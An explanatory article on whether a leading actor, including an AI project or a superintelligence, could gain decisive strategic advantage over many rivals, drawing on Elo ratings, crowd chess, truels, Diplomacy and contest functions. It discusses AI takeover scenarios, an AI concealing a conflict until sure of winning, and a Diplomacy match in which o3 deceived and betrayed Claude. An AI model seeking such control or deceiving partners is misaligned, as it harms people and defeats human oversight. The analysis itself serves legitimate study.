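# Can a single leading actor take control against many rivals?

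## What does it mean for one actor to take control against many rivals?

Political scientists have long studied what happens when one state grows stronger than every other, and economists study the same situation among firms. More recently, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether the first developer of a very powerful system could end up governing everyone else. Three terms apply to all these cases. The leader is the strongest actor in a contest, by whatever measure is in use, such as warships, sales or computing power. The field is all the leader's rivals taken together, whether or not they cooperate. Control is the power to impose one's decisions on every rival.

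A leader that wants control has to deal with all of its rivals, not only the runner-up. People often infer control from comparing the leader with the runner-up, but that comparison leaves out the other rivals.

### Four claims that people run together

Calling a country or company dominant may mean that it ranks first, that it could beat any one rival, that it could beat all its rivals combined, or that it could rule them after defeating them.

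A leading actor may hold only a small share of the total. A firm with 12 percent of a market is the leader if no other firm has more than 11. An actor may also lead on a measure that does not decide the contest, since the largest economy does not necessarily have the best army.

An actor that can beat each of its rivals one on one may still lose if they join together. The United States, for example, produces about a quarter of world output, more than any other country but only a third of what the others produce together. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a future in which larger economies grow faster. Even in that model, the United States would fall behind if it acted alone, because the other countries could trade with one another as a bloc three times its size. To outgrow the rest, a leader would need to start with more than half of world output.

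The word "combined" is also ambiguous. A leader too weak to fight all its rivals at once may be strong enough to fight them one at a time, if those not yet under attack stay out of the fighting.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described rule on a world scale as a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

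Few victories come close to giving one actor control over its rivals. American forces drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in 2001 with vastly better weapons, but twenty years later the Taliban governed the country again. Leadership in peacetime also falls short of control. *Collections* (2023), on the history blog ACOUP, describes the United States as the leader of an informal coalition and finds "empire" a poor word for its position. The power to destroy rivals is not enough either, and the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have wrecked the other, but neither could set the other's taxes.

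The four claims do not each depend on the one before, since an actor can end up ruling rivals that it could never have beaten all at once. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and within about three years had conquered the Aztec empire. Readers debated this case under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group. One stressed that a few hundred men had defeated millions, and that Francisco Pizarro then did it again in Peru. Others replied that European diseases were a large part of the cause, and that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers, mistakenly believing that they would keep a good position afterwards. Both sides have a point. The Spaniards did come to rule, and they managed it because they never had to face everyone together.

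### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term that most of the AI debate now uses, "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one when it has "a level of technological and other advantages" large enough for it to achieve "complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the actor's situation. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, because the rivals have changed.

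Grace summarises Bostrom's chapter as asking whether a single AI project will gain such an advantage, and whether it will then use the advantage to form a singleton. The answer to the first question depends on the gap between the leading project and the others, which ranged from a few months to a few years in the historical cases Bostrom looked at. A lead of a few months would matter more if AI improved very fast, and less if ideas spread from one project to another.

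Having a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is different from using it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that its holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. The standard example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. One member of Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another thought this unlikely because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it.

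Nobody can settle that now. But the example shows why it is risky to conclude that nobody has had a chance to rule the world just because nobody has done so. As a third reader remarked, a government that saw even odds of world supremacy and its own destruction would probably decline the gamble, but an AI without that aversion to risk might accept it. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would be more likely than a human group to press such an advantage.

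The definition also assumes one actor with one set of decisions. Suppose that all the copies of an AI system together could outperform the rest of humanity. Grace observes that if thousands of different owners direct those copies, the system may have no strategic advantage, because it doesn't act as a unit. She adds that this is the usual outcome for new technologies. A similar problem can arise inside a victorious state. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever operates the decisive system turns it against the government that paid for it.

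### The 2019 argument about coalitions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to Bostrom's scenario in a short dissent in Grace's 2014 notes. He wrote that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or at least through one country or wartime alliance. A small group with a technical edge will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the edge is large enough to make up for the group's size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Sharing technology is more dangerous during war because it may arm the enemy, but even then he expected coalitions to form and pool their technology until at most a handful of factions remained.

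By 2019 many people in the field held some version of this view. They expected AI to improve gradually, in many places at once, with several projects always close behind the first, and they expected coalitions to offset any technological lead the frontrunner had. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could still take control even if progress was gradual. He adopted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw a 30 percent or greater chance that a single project would at some point be able to take over the world.

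He argued by historical analogy that, on several occasions during the industrial era, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. He expressed this comparison in Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should give the same advantage as those thirty years. A project might build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's.

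Kokotajlo gave two answers about coalitions. He thought rivals would find it harder to share AI research than to run a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He also said that a successful coalition is just another project, so one project would still have won. The second answer is a large concession. If the rivals merge and prevail, the original leader has not taken control, and the merged group counts as a single actor only if it stays together.

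Christiano replied in the comments that AI progress depends more on computing power, energy and data than on rare individuals. A project needs to buy those things from the rest of the economy, so one that refuses to sell its technology will fall behind competitors that trade. If so, the "coalition" against a secretive leader needs no treaty, because it consists of everyone else in the world economy trading as usual.

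Kokotajlo doubted that the others could hold back the leader through ordinary trade. They would have to stop it from using their discoveries, and a large, loose group leaks more than a single company does. If they had the political power to enforce a worldwide embargo, they could presumably annex the leader or shut it down instead. He granted that the second to tenth projects could gang up and decisively beat the first, but noted that the second to tenth most powerful states could do the same to the most powerful one and usually don't. He expected two or three blocs of almost equal strength.

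This is a good answer to anyone who treats the rivals' combined strength as proof that they will unite, but it is weaker as a prediction. In most years the strongest state is not about to rule the others, so they have little reason to unite against it. How they behave when it does try to rule them is a separate historical question, and Kokotajlo gave no examples to support his remark.

Christiano found it plausible that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress speeds up. He thought this was far less likely for a company, which would need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else.

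In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his original argument, about secret discoveries. He also explained that he had pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology and perhaps some skullduggery, rather than fighting a war against it. Forethought considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible" that one could.

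Kokotajlo has since made a bolder claim about countries. In a 2025 discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he wrote that even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in self-improving AI, provided the rest of the world did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. That condition leaves most of the question of what rivals would do unanswered.

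Experts disagree widely, and Amadori and colleagues sort their views into three doctrines. Proponents of the "dominance doctrine" believe that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others, because AI that does AI research will widen any initial lead. Proponents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without allowing any one actor to prevail. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" expect that no human actor will keep control of superintelligence, whoever builds it.

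### Coalitions, and why rivals may not form them

International relations has terms for how weaker actors respond to a strong one, and they apply easily to other settings.

A coalition is a group of actors that combine their strength against others. For example, four households might share the cost of a lawyer to fight a property developer because none of them could afford to fight alone. Balancing means arming or allying against the strongest or most threatening actor. Two political parties that dislike each other are balancing when they agree on a joint candidate to unseat a powerful mayor.

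Bandwagoning means joining the strongest actor instead of opposing it, as when a child starts carrying the school bully's bag. Buck-passing means leaving the burden of resistance to another rival. For example, every tenant in a building may want the landlord to deal with a noisy neighbour, while each waits for somebody else to complain.

Rivals can pass the buck even when they dislike the leader and see the danger clearly. They may all want the leader stopped, yet each may leave the job to another, so we learn little about what they will do by adding up their resources. An article in IP Quarterly, a foreign-policy magazine, notes that today's middle powers would together represent most of the world's economy and population, and that they include leading universities and some advanced militaries. Its headline nevertheless says that their chances of strategic alignment don't look good.

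### What the answer depends on

Whether a leader can take control depends on how large its lead is, whether its rivals act together, whether it can fight them one at a time, and how long the lead lasts.

How large a lead an actor needs depends heavily on its size at the start. Christiano's billion-dollar team had to multiply its productivity by 10,000, while a country with a quarter of world output only has to double its share to reach half. The leader needs a larger lead if its rivals cooperate, but they have to do so early, because an alliance that forms after the leader has absorbed half the field can draw on only the other half. A leader that can choose which rival to fight only needs to be stronger than that rival and whoever comes to help it.

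Time matters because conquest takes a while and techniques spread. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still took four years longer to build its own. An American government that wanted to exploit its monopoly therefore had until 1949.

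## What do chess ratings and other games tell us about a leader facing a field?

Kokotajlo's claim that the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of thirty years earlier depends on a measure of strength, which he took from chess. The physicist Arpad Elo introduced his rating system around 1960 for American tournament players. Organisers in Go, other sports and video games have since adopted it, and AI researchers use it to rank language models. Games are attractive for studying leaders and their rivals because people can play them thousands of times under known conditions, which they can't do with wars.

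### How Elo ratings work

An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength. If d is one player's rating minus the other's, the first player's expected score in a game between them is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Two equally rated players each expect to score a half. Every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so a player rated 400 points higher expects about 91 percent of the available score, and one rated 800 points higher expects 99 percent.

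After each game, the rating system compares the actual score with the expected one and moves both players' ratings by a fraction of a fixed step. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives this step as 16 or 32 points in Elo's original scheme. With a step of 32, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains only 3 points by winning and loses 29 by losing. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so giving every player an extra 1,000 points would not change any prediction.

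### Ratings for nations

Kokotajlo proposed rating the war-making ability of states and alliances. He guessed that Germany stood about 400 points above Poland in 1939, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg. Under the chess rating formula, Germany then had a 91 percent chance of beating Poland and at least a 99 percent chance of beating Luxembourg. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them a 15 percent chance of winning. The rest of the world defeated them, but he reasoned that its victory was not guaranteed.

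In his comparisons across thirty years, he claimed leads of about 400 points or more, such as Germany's in 1939 over the entire world of around 1910. His evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he meant roughly that one new ship could defeat a whole fleet of old ones. He also wrote that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

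That last condition matters a great deal because in 1910 several states, each vastly stronger than most countries, held one another in check. A bigger lead over the weaker countries would not have changed this.

The countries' ratings are guesses. A chess player's rating summarises dozens or hundreds of games, whereas Germany and Poland fought once in 1939. The procedure turns a historical judgement ("Germany was very likely to win") into a number, which the formula then turns back into the same judgement. Using a number does no harm and makes the judgement easier to argue with, as long as nobody mistakes the number for evidence.

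### Nine rivals, one after another

Suppose a leader plays one game against each of nine equally strong rivals and never draws. The rating formula gives its chance of winning a single game, and raising that chance to the ninth power gives its chance of beating all nine.

| Leader's rating advantage | Wins a single game | Beats all nine in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 2% |
| 200 points | 76% | 8% |
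| 400 points | 91% | 42% |
| 800 points | 99% | 91% |

A leader with a 100-point rating advantage is the clear favourite in every game but has almost no chance of winning all of them. It needs an advantage of about 440 points to have an even chance of winning the whole series.

When the lead is large, facing n rivals in succession instead of one is like losing 400 × log₁₀(n) rating points, or about 380 points when n is nine. So an 800-point leader does about as well against nine rivals as a 400-point leader does against one. The loss grows slowly with the number of rivals, since going from nine to ninety adds only another 400 points. A leader with an enormous advantage therefore has little to fear from the number of its rivals, provided that they come one at a time.

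The player with the 100-point lead may still finish first in a tournament, with an expected score of 5.8 points out of nine, more than anyone else's. A chess champion can lose a couple of games and keep the title, but someone trying to conquer nine countries may not survive the first defeat. The calculation also treats the games as independent. In a real series of wars, the leader might gain the factories of the first country it defeats, or might have to leave half its army there to occupy it.

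### What a rating leaves out

The Elo formula places every player on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must be an even stronger favourite against C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that Elo is useless there. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between paper and rock, even though paper always wins.

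The same thing happens in serious games such as Go. Balduzzi and colleagues compared seven versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and an older program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo relied on a network that estimates who is winning (the value version), and another on a network that suggests moves (the policy version). The value version beat the policy version in 70 percent of their games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent. Elo ratings put the policy version on top and gave it a 59 percent chance of beating the value version, which in fact usually beat it.

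A rating also depends on who else is in the pool. A player's rating goes up if the organisers add more copies of an opponent that it beats. This is a problem when comparing countries, because most of the world's nearly 200 states are small, and a large state could earn a high rating by beating them without being able to defeat its one serious rival.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when there are no cycles. Suppose player A wins 55 percent of its games against both B and C, and B wins 95 percent of its games against C. A is favored against both, but Elo ranks B higher because B averages 70 percent and A only 55. Beating weak opponents reliably and beating the strongest opponent are separate abilities, and a single rating can't measure both.

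Cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, matter more in some games than in others. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a video game about building and commanding armies. They found essentially no cycles among chess players who had met often enough to give reliable figures, but the StarCraft results were less orderly.

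Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the statistical model behind Elo on eight sets of real results, from Scrabble to comparisons of language models, and rejected it in all eight. Yet in six of them, Elo or a close relative still predicted the next game better than more elaborate systems did. The elaborate systems can represent cycles, but they need far more games than most players had played. This is a reasonable defence of rough comparisons like Kokotajlo's, because states fight one another even less often than Scrabble players meet. When data are that scarce, one crude number per country may be the best anyone can do, though someone still has to estimate that number.

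In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied nine games and found that rock-paper-scissors cycles were most common among middling strategies and became rarer as players approached perfect play. They compare this pattern to a spinning top, which is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip. If struggles for power follow the same pattern, weaker rivals can't count on a counter-strategy to stop a leader who is far above them.

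A Go experiment shows that weaker rivals might still find a weakness in a much stronger player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their programs weren't good at Go, but they won more than 97 percent of the games by luring KataGo into terrible blunders. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer. KataGo remained vulnerable even after extra training against the attack. A leader with many rivals has to worry that each will try something different, since only one needs to find a weakness like this.

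Coalitions cause a further difficulty, because ratings cannot be added together. Three players rated 1,500 do not make one player rated 4,500. Only differences between ratings count, so giving everyone an extra 1,000 points should change nothing, but it would add 3,000 to the team's total and only 1,000 to its opponent's. Kokotajlo avoided this problem by treating each alliance as a single player with its own rating. That is legitimate, but it means guessing how strong the alliance is, which is what we wanted to find out. We can't work that out from individual ratings either, since Napoleon, whom at least one statistical ranking places first among all generals, lost to a coalition of lesser ones.

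### Champions against crowds

Chess offers some direct evidence on what happens when many weaker players combine against a stronger one. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began an internet game against "the World". Anyone could vote on the World's next move, and the most popular move was played. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, when 51 percent of the voters chose to resign.

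The crowd did far better than its average member could have done. Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World*, an essay on mass collaboration, that Kasparov put more effort into this game than into any other in his career and gained a decisive advantage only after move 51. On one turn, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. The World also had to debate its plans on a public forum, which Kasparov read.

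Of the World's four young coaches, Irina Krush, the 15-year-old United States women's champion, made most of the difference. She collected the best ideas from the forum and published a tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended, and stronger players began sending their analysis through her. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), Kasparov apparently helped design the coalition against him by suggesting that junior players serve as its coaches.

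Readers of Nielsen's essay disagreed about what the crowd had contributed. One argued that the average quality of the voters was irrelevant, and that Kasparov plus twenty fools would play like Kasparov as long as the fools did what he told them. On this view, a handful of experts held out against Kasparov while thousands of others voted as instructed. The same reader would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters to beat Kasparov if they worked together at one move a day. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions and quite a few had made significant ones. Krush has the same role in both accounts, and the World had no equivalent of her when it lost badly to an earlier champion, Anatoly Karpov, in a previous game.

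Later games suggest that organisation matters more than numbers:

- In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand defeated nearly 70,000 players.
- In May 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, could only draw with 143,000, as TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reported for the website Chess.com.
- In late 2025 Levy Rozman beat 225,000, according to TarjeiJS, in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*. Rozman is an International Master, one title below grandmaster.
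- In early 2026 Judit Polgar, the strongest woman in the history of chess, checkmated 77,000 players in 27 moves, as told by TarjeiJS, in *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*.

The largest crowd lost to Rozman, a far weaker player than Carlsen. Its coaches could not persuade voters to stop exchanging pieces, which one coach blamed on "capturing fever". On move 17 the voters pushed a pawn that gave Rozman's knight a superb square, a mistake they had narrowly avoided a move earlier. In the Carlsen game, 35 percent of voters chose a move on move five that would have lost a piece, and it failed by only 700 votes.

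Voting works well when people make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (2024) trained a program on games by chess players below a certain rating and found that it could play better than any of them. It did so only when it had to choose the move it rated most probable, which amounts to taking a majority vote among those players. The other players' sensible moves then outweigh one player's blunder. But if most voters are tempted by the same bad move, as Rozman's opponents were, they will play it.

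These games favored the crowd in that all the voters wanted the same result, and Carlsen couldn't offer some of them a share of the victory in return for a bad move. But the crowd's size gave it no extra material. A coalition of states has more soldiers and factories than any one of its members, while 143,000 chess players still had only sixteen pieces between them.

### Skill against material

By tradition, a strong chess player may give a weaker opponent odds, which means starting without some pieces. The blogger titotal used odds in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to test how much material can make up for a lack of skill.

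titotal had a rating of about 1,100 and played against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. In an equal game the formula gives the human one chance in 1.3 million. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With Stockfish missing both bishops, the score was about even, so two bishops were worth nearly 2,450 rating points. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row, then managed a draw, and needed some thirty more to get a win.

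The winning method was to avoid blunders and swap pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5 and a bishop or knight 3, the human began the queen-odds games with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. After both sides had exchanged their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 percent. Each equal trade increased the human's percentage advantage and left the program with fewer pieces to set traps with.

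The rook result shows that a player can have a resource without being able to use it. A rook is nominally worth nearly as much as two bishops, but it starts in a corner behind its own pawns and usually becomes powerful only late in the game. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on even terms, and by the time titotal could use the extra rook, most of the advantage was gone.

Skill also changes what an extra piece is worth. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is about as good as an International Master, but perhaps 50 points among average eight-year-olds, who lose pieces by accident all the time. Similarly, a coalition with more resources of every kind may still lack the skill to benefit from them.

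Critics of the experiment replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent because it assumes that the other side will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it rates every plan as losing and doesn't look for moves that would confuse a human who is likely to make mistakes. Strong human players look for such moves when they give odds.

Programs built to play at a handicap have since shown that the critics had a good point. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, another top program, produced versions designed to play with fewer pieces against opponents who make human mistakes. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that an early version, playing without one of its knights, performed at a rating of about 2,630 in games lasting ten minutes or more and 2,700 in faster ones, which is the level of a very strong grandmaster. The extra knight helped the humans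 less when they had less time to think. In games with about a minute for each player, the program won 178, drew 2 and lost none against opponents with an average rating of 2,560.

In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, played sixteen games against a newer version of Leela that started each game without one of its knights. He won the first game, lost thirteen of the next fifteen and drew the other two, for a score of 12.5 percent. Kaufman, writing in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), noted that this was much better than other elite players had managed. Members of the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games, without a win. By Elo's formula, the program was about 550 points stronger than those players even without the knight. By March 2026 the handicap had grown. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026)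 describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over thirty fast games in which the program starts without its queen and the player starts without a knight.

So there is no fixed rate at which material makes up for skill. It depends on whether the stronger player knows how to exploit the weaker one's mistakes, and on how much time both have. But titotal is still right about the broader point that some imbalances are too great for any amount of skill to overcome, because nobody can win at chess with only a king.

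titotal wanted to know whether humanity could defeat a hostile AI by weight of resources, and accepted that the real world differs from chess in ways that favour the cleverer side, such as secrets, new technologies and betrayal. On the other hand, the imbalance of resources could be far larger than a queen if people discovered the AI early. A reader objected that a truly superior AI would not let anyone notice a conflict until it was sure of winning. The same reader mentioned strategy video games, where the computer often gets huge extra resources at the higher difficulty levels and good human players beat it anyway. This supports the cleverer side, whichever side that is.

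In titotal's games and Leela's, as in all chess, the players also set up the board again after every game. But in a war or a market, the winner of the first round usually starts the second with more than the loser.

### Three-person duels

Everything so far has involved two sides. With three, being the best can become a disadvantage. The economist Martin Shubik gave the standard example in 1954 in "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?"

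Suppose three people are in a gunfight. Ann hits her target 80 percent of the time, Bob 60 percent and Cal 40 percent. They all fire at the same moment, and the survivors keep firing in rounds until at most one is left. Ann would be the favourite in a duel against either man. Against Bob, she would be the sole survivor 35 percent of the time and he would be 13 percent of the time. In the remaining cases they would kill each other. Against Cal, she would be the sole survivor 55 percent of the time and he would be 9 percent of the time.

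Now put all three in the field together. Each would rather face the weaker of the other two later on, so each aims at the better shot. Ann fires at Bob, while Bob and Cal both fire at Ann. She gets through the first round only if both of them miss, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent. Bob gets through it 20 percent of the time. Nobody is aiming at Cal. In 61 percent of cases Ann and Bob both fall in the first round and Cal has won already. If one follows the other cases to the end, the chances of being the last one standing are:

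| | Hits the target | Survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 11% |
| Bob | 60% | 8% |
| Cal | 40% | 69% |

In the remaining 12 percent of cases nobody survives.

Better shooting hardly helps Ann. If she never missed, her chance of survival would rise from 11 percent to only 14, because she can still shoot only one man per round while two men shoot at her. Timing helps her much more. If she never missed and could also fire before the others drew their pistols, she would kill Bob at once, face a single shot from Cal, and survive 60 percent of the time. She would also benefit from hiding her skill, since Cal fires at whoever he believes is the best shot.

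Bob and Cal are each looking after themselves and have no alliance, so the usual doubts about coalitions, that the members will quarrel or leave the work to one another, don't apply. But Bob helps to bring down the leader and ends up with the worst chance of the three, so he might well listen if Ann proposed that they deal with Cal first.

"The Truel" (1997), by D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, analyses many versions of the game and shows that the result also depends on rules such as who fires first, how much ammunition there is, and whether players may hold their fire. If three players who never miss fire in turn and may pass, whoever shoots first kills one opponent and is then killed by the other. The field therefore restrains every player, including the leader, and all three can stay alive indefinitely.

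### Poker and Diplomacy

Computers took longer to master games with several players, partly for a mathematical reason. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is always a strategy that can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With three or more players, that guarantee disappears because the others' choices can combine to hurt a player, even unintentionally.

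In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals at six-player poker. It played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won by a clear margin. Much of this success against a whole field depended on the rules of poker, which forbid players to team up. Every player also began each hand with the same number of chips, so nobody was ever knocked out and Pluribus could not use its winnings to pressure the others.

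The board game Diplomacy is a better model of politics. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and a player wins outright by controlling more than half of the map's 34 supply centres. No player can make much progress alone, so they negotiate in private before every turn, but their promises aren't binding. In 2022 researchers at Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. It finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game, and its average score was more than double that of its opponents.

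That average score was about 26 percent of the available points, compared with 14 percent for an equal share among seven players. Cicero was thus one of the strongest players in the league, but the other six players at the table still took roughly three quarters of the points. Cicero also had to co-operate with people to get its share. It could not outplay them one by one, because a lone army in this game rarely dislodges another.

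In June 2025 the media company Every published the results of a series of matches in which language models played the same game against one another. One match went almost exactly as the theory of balancing predicts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to victory when OpenAI's o3 secretly organised a coalition to stop it. o3 needed the support of Gemini's loyal ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and won it by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. The coalition held Gemini back, and o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won the game.

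It was a single game, and the models in it are now well behind the best. But it suggests that coalitions may not keep power divided. The rivals combined to stop the leader, and their success led to another player winning.

### What a game can prove

Games are most useful as a source of counterexamples, since one is enough to refute a general rule. Ann's case shows that a player who can beat each rival singly won't necessarily come out on top when they all meet. Leela's victories over grandmasters who were a knight ahead show that having more resources doesn't always protect a side from a cleverer opponent.

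We can't learn from games how often either thing happens among states or companies. A game's designers decide how many players there are, what each one starts with, and whether they may form alliances, but in politics people fight over those things. Elo's formula also has no term for soldiers, money or computers, so we can't use it to calculate how much more of them a leader would need to beat two rivals instead of one.

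## How large must a lead be to beat the rest, together or one at a time?

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's resources into its chance of winning. The most widely used one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who applied it to lobbying in 1980. If one side puts in resources x and the other puts in y, the first side's chance of winning is:

p = x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

The resources can be soldiers, money or anything else that helps a side to win. The exponent γ (gamma) is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly superior resources raise the chance of winning. If γ is 0, resources make no difference and every contest is a coin toss. If γ is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total resources, so a side with three quarters of them wins three times out of four. If γ is above 1, the side with more resources wins more often than its share would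 suggest, and if γ is very large, a side with only slightly more almost always wins.

The odds of winning are the ratio of the two sides' resources raised to the power γ. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. To get those odds here, a side needs ten times its opponent's resources if γ is 1, about three times if γ is 2, and a hundred times if γ is 0.5.

### A leader with three units and nine rivals with one

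Suppose a leader has 3 units of resources and each of its nine rivals has 1. The leader is well ahead of every rival but owns only a quarter of the total. Each time it wins a fight, it takes all the loser's resources, but a single defeat eliminates it.

| γ | Beats one rival | Beats all nine united | Beats all nine, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 25% |
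| 2 | 90% | 10% | 74% |

In the last column, when γ is 2, the leader has a 9/10 chance of winning its first fight, 3 units against 1. If it wins, it has 4 units and a 16/17 chance of winning the second. By the ninth fight it has 11 units and a 121/122 chance. Multiplying the nine chances gives a 74 percent chance of winning every fight. If the leader gained nothing from its victories, its chance would stay at 90 percent in each fight, and its chance of winning all nine would be 39 percent.

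When γ is 1, it makes no difference to the leader whether the rivals unite. When γ is 0.5, the leader would prefer them to unite, because luck plays such a large part that one fight against all nine is safer than nine separate fights, each with a good chance of an upset.

We can also turn the question round and ask how many units the leader needs for an even chance of beating everyone.

| γ | Against all nine united | Against all nine, one at a time |
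|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 units | about 150 units |
| 1 | 9 units | 9 units |
| 2 | 9 units | about 1.6 units |

A leader always needs as much as all its rivals combined to beat them together. If it faces them one at a time, the lead it needs depends on γ and could be almost any size.

### How decisive are real battles?

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated γ at 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and at 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. A side twice as strong as its enemy would win 62 percent of the time at the first value and 91 percent at the second.

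The leader's chances depend heavily on which of these two values we use. With the seventeenth-century figure, it has a 32 percent chance of beating the nine rivals united and an 11 percent chance of beating them one at a time. With the Second World War figure, those chances are 2 percent and 96 percent.

The estimates are not strictly comparable, because the older records count soldiers and the newer ones rate each side's overall combat power. That rating can include advantages that a head count misses, so a lead in combat power would naturally look more decisive than a lead in numbers. The formula also leaves a lot unexplained. It correctly predicted the winner in 68 percent of the seventeenth-century battles, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

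A war usually has more than one battle, and this favours the stronger side. A side with a 62 percent chance of winning each battle has a 77 percent chance of winning at least five out of nine, if the battles are independent. For the war as a whole, that corresponds to a γ of about 1.8. Wars in the seventeenth century may therefore have favoured the stronger side even though the outcomes of single battles were close to random.

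Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, looked for but did not find clear evidence on how resources affect the chance of victory. They cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who concluded from the Napoleonic wars that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost, even to Napoleon. That would require a γ of about 4 or more. Hwang mentions Stephen Biddle's contrary argument that tactics largely decide modern battles and can make superior numbers almost irrelevant.

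The exponent may also depend on how people fight. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) associates conventional war with values of γ above 1 and guerrilla war with values below 1. A leader may face both kinds of war in the same country, first conventional war when it defeats the army and then guerrilla war when it tries to govern.

### A world of warring kingdoms

Our example assumes that the nine rivals wait for their turn. Dziubiński and colleagues studied what happens when everyone can attack. In their model, each kingdom on a map has a ruler and a stock of resources. A randomly chosen ruler may stay at peace or attack neighbours one after another, using all the kingdom's resources each time. The winner takes the loser's land, resources and borders, and the loser is out. Play continues until one ruler is left or all decline to attack. The rulers look ahead, and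 each tries to end up with as much as possible on average.

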